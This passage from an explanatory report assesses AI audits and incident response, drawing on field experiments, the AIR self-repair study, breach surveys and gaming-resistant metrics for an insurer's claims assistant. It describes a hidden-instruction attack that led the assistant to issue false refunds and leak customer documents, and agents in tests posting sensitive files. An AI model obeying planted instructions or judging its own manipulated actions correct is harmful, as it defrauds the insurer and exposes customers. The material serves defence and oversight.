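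An insurer can avoid the same weakness in its internal rules. If each department decides whether its own AI system needs an audit, the awkward systems may never be audited. Someone outside the department should make that decision and record the reason for every exemption.

### Two field experiments from other industries

Stronger evidence that inspections change behaviour comes from workplaces and factories, where researchers could use random selection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied California's workplace safety agency, which had randomly picked some sites in dangerous industries to inspect. They compared 409 inspected sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell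 by 26%.

Random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected sites were already better run. But two features of the study don't carry over easily to AI. The inspectors worked for the government and could fine an employer, which an internal auditor can't do. The researchers also counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which people file whether or not an inspector has visited. An AI audit, by contrast, often improves the logs and alerts that reveal incidents, so an insurer could record more incidents after an audit even if fewer occurred.

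Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether it matters who pays the auditor. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own. Over two years, the researchers applied different rules to a randomly chosen group of plants:

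- They assigned the auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

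This experiment is the best available evidence for Brundage and colleagues' concern about paid auditors. It also suggests that Illinois's ban on payments that depend on the findings may not be enough, because developers there still choose their auditors. But the experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the safety of an AI system, because two technicians at the same chimney should get similar numbers, while two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a reply misled a customer.

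An insurer could still copy most of the design. The board's audit committee, not the claims department, would choose the auditor and agree on a fixed fee before the work starts. A second reader would recheck a random sample of the conversations the auditor passed. The auditor should know about the recheck but not which conversations are in the sample.

### Whether incidents become shorter

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the most direct experiment on faster response, removes people from the response by building it into the AI agent itself. A developer writes a rule in three parts: the tool that triggers a check, a plain-language description of the incident, and the repair. In one example, whenever the agent runs code, a check looks for sensitive files copied into an unprotected folder. If it finds one, the agent is instructed to delete the copy and look for others. The agent then abandons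 its original task and writes a second rule that blocks similar plans in future.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated household, and one used a web browser. The agents received risky tasks from existing test collections. The totals below add up the results for each kind of task.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Blocked in future |
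|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that could be repaired | 535 |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These rates are high, but Xiao and colleagues counted no repairs in 18 of the 25 categories of coding task, which account for 445 of the 567 incidents. The harm in those categories was irreversible, as when the agent had already posted a sensitive file online. AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so even detection within seconds may be too late. The insurer's ledger check avoids this problem because it blocks a false refund before the money leaves.

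Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the test collections' own descriptions of the risks, so they knew roughly what would go wrong. A real response team lacks that advantage. Nobody at the insurer, for example, had described the November fraud beforehand. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, with a few examples to work from, detection fell to 85% for the code agent, 89% for the browser agent and 96% for the household agent.

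AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3.5%, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms a month at the insurer's volume. The agents failed to finish 32 of those 85 tasks, 27 of them in the browser. Safe tasks took about 40% longer with the checks on.

Finally, the agent checks its own actions. If a hidden instruction causes the claims assistant to treat a customer as having paid twice, the assistant may also rate the refund as correct. An outside check against the ledger would be safer. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to a person or a second system, but that works only if the agent flags them.

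The checks took 7 to 12 seconds on average and the repairs 11 to 26. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing these times with the days or months that organisations report for a breach, because AIR's times cover a single step by one agent. No analyst has to wake a manager, phone the provider or work out which customers to tell. When the researchers removed the written repair steps and let the agent improvise, repairs succeeded less often and took longer. This is consistent with the usual advice that human teams write playbooks in advance, though people may improvise better than GPT-5 did.

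Surveys cover real organisations, but they can't show what caused the differences between them. The 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Those that used AI and automation extensively in their security work identified and contained breaches 80 days faster than those that used none, and their costs were $1.9 million lower. IBM sells such products, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A company that can afford extensive automation probably also has more analysts, better logs and newer systems, any of which could account for the 80 days. The comparison also concerns security teams that use AI, not teams that audit it or share work with AI engineers.

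In the same survey, 97% of the organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application said they lacked proper access controls for AI. This does not by itself show whether the controls help, because it needs to be compared with the same figure for organisations that had no such breach. If 97% of those also lacked controls, the survey would provide no evidence that controls prevent breaches. A figure of only 50% would show a strong association between lacking controls and having a breach, but would not prove that controls prevent breaches.

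Expert opinion favours preparation. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank AI incident response playbooks third among the field's most cost-effective projects. Fourteen workshop participants rated how important each project was, seven other experts estimated the effort, and researchers counted existing work on it. The score is:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

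The playbooks rank third only because the published list omits a higher-scoring project on protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, which already appears in the list of most important projects. Playbooks also rank well because they seem cheap and few people are working on them. Their importance score of 11.5 is the second lowest of the 20 projects whose scores the paper reports in detail.

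That score is fragile too, because Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives a single top rating a very large effect. The average for playbooks is above 10, so at least one participant must have given them a 5. If one participant who gave a 5 had given a 4 instead, the average would have dropped by at least 6.4, the cost-effectiveness score would have fallen from 1.00 to about 0.44, and playbooks would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the small groups and stretched scale make the results sensitive to individual opinions. They also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security audits and red-teaming, and that RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. This conflict of interest affects the ranking of audits more than that of playbooks.

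So AIR, the survey and the ranking do not measure whether an audit or a joint team shortened an incident in a working organisation. A study that did would be expensive. Suppose companies have two AI incidents a year on average and audits reduce that by 9.4%, the effect Levine and colleagues found for injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 850 audited and 850 unaudited companies for a year, even if incidents occurred independently. Detecting a change in duration would be harder still, because a few very long incidents dominate the average.

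A company with many systems could run a smaller version. With 40 assistants, for example, it could audit a random 20 in spring and the rest in autumn, plant the same harmless faults in all 40 over the summer, and compare how long staff take to notice and contain the faults in each group. It could test joint response by randomly sending half of the alerts to a joint team and the rest through the ordinary queue. The results would apply mainly to the company's own staff and systems.

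### Measures an organisation can use

Most organisations will have to judge their audits and incident response by a few measures of their own. Staff quickly learn to improve a number without improving the work, so each measure needs a strict definition. The table applies four such measures to the claims assistant. The results for planted faults and repeat findings are invented for illustration, and the times come from the attack in November.

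| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harm to the moment a responsible person recognises it | 20:04 to 21:44, or 100 minutes |
| Time to contain | From recognition to the action after which the harm stops | 21:44 to 22:03, or 19 minutes |
| Share of planted faults found | Planted faults found, divided by faults planted | 7 of 10 |
| Repeat findings | Closed findings whose cause has returned, divided by closed findings rechecked | 2 of 8 |

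**Time to detect** depends on which event counts as the start of the incident. The attacker received three practice refunds in late October, and if the incident began then, detection took more than two weeks instead of 100 minutes. The investigators, not the team being measured, should choose the starting point.

Logging trivial events can also lower the average detection time. Suppose an insurer has ten incidents in a year, nine found within an hour and one after 60 days. The average is about six days. If the SOC also logs 40 trivial events that it noticed within an hour, the average drops to about 30 hours, even though detection hasn't improved. The insurer should set the threshold for an incident in advance and report the median and the longest delay alongside the average.

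Searching for old faults can make this measure worse. When the insurer searched a year of refunds, it found eight unnoticed mistakes, some of them many months old. A manager whose bonus depended on the average would have been better off not searching. Faults found by a new search should therefore go in a separate list, so that the current staff are credited with finding them and not blamed for the delay.

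It also helps to record who noticed each incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. An insurer could calculate the share of its own incidents that people reported and try to reduce it. The easiest way to do that would be to make complaining harder, so the insurer should also track the number of complaints and investigate if both fall together.

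**Time to contain** looks shorter if the team measures only up to its first action. The analyst turned off uploads at 21:52, which would give eight minutes, but another refund went out at 21:58. The team should use the payment ledger, not the incident ticket, to determine when the harm stopped.

The team can also log the start of containment late. If the analyst had recorded the moment of recognition as 22:00, the measured containment time would have been three minutes instead of 19, and detection time would have been 16 minutes longer. A SOC judged only on containment would look better at the expense of whoever is responsible for detection. The total time from first harm to last action would still be 119 minutes, so a joint team should be accountable for the total.

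Shutting down the assistant at every alert would also contain every incident quickly, but each hour offline turns away about 280 customers. The insurer should report lost service alongside containment time, or it will reward this approach.

**The share of planted faults found** is the only one of the four measures that includes what the auditors missed. Someone outside the audit team makes ten harmful changes to a safe copy of the system, such as widening the account's permissions, switching off a filter, restoring an old prompt and stopping a log feed. The same person also makes five approved, harmless changes, because auditors who report everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score. A sealed list records all 15 changes, and the auditors know only that the copy may contain planted faults. Afterwards, the person who made the changes counts the faults the auditors found, those they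 missed and the harmless changes they reported as faults.

If an audit finds 7 of 10 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Distinguishing an audit that finds 70% of such faults from one that finds 50% would require roughly 90 planted faults for each. The list of missed faults is therefore more useful than the score. If all three missed faults were in the logging, the next audit should spend more time there.

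Auditors can score higher if the planter chooses obvious faults or a friendly colleague leaks the list. Basing the faults on real incidents and near misses keeps them realistic. Using new faults and a different planter each time stops auditors from learning one person's habits. The score doesn't measure how well auditors find faults that the planter didn't think of.

Repeat findings show whether repairs last, but their number depends on what people count as the same fault. October's finding and November's leak of 40 customers' documents both involved a hidden instruction, but the first concerned the database and the second the search tool. The claims systems manager could fairly call the leak a new finding, while an auditor could say it had the same cause, because in both cases only the model's good behaviour protected the files. The auditor's reading is more useful, since it would have led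 someone to check the search tool in October.

The insurer should therefore label each finding with its cause and have someone other than the owner decide whether a new finding repeats an earlier one. Owners can still lower the rate by never closing difficult findings or by asking a manager to accept the risk, and auditors can lower it by rechecking only the easy repairs. To prevent this, the insurer can choose at random which findings to recheck and publish three counts beside the rate: findings open past their deadline, findings whose risk a manager accepted, and closed findings that nobody has rechecked.
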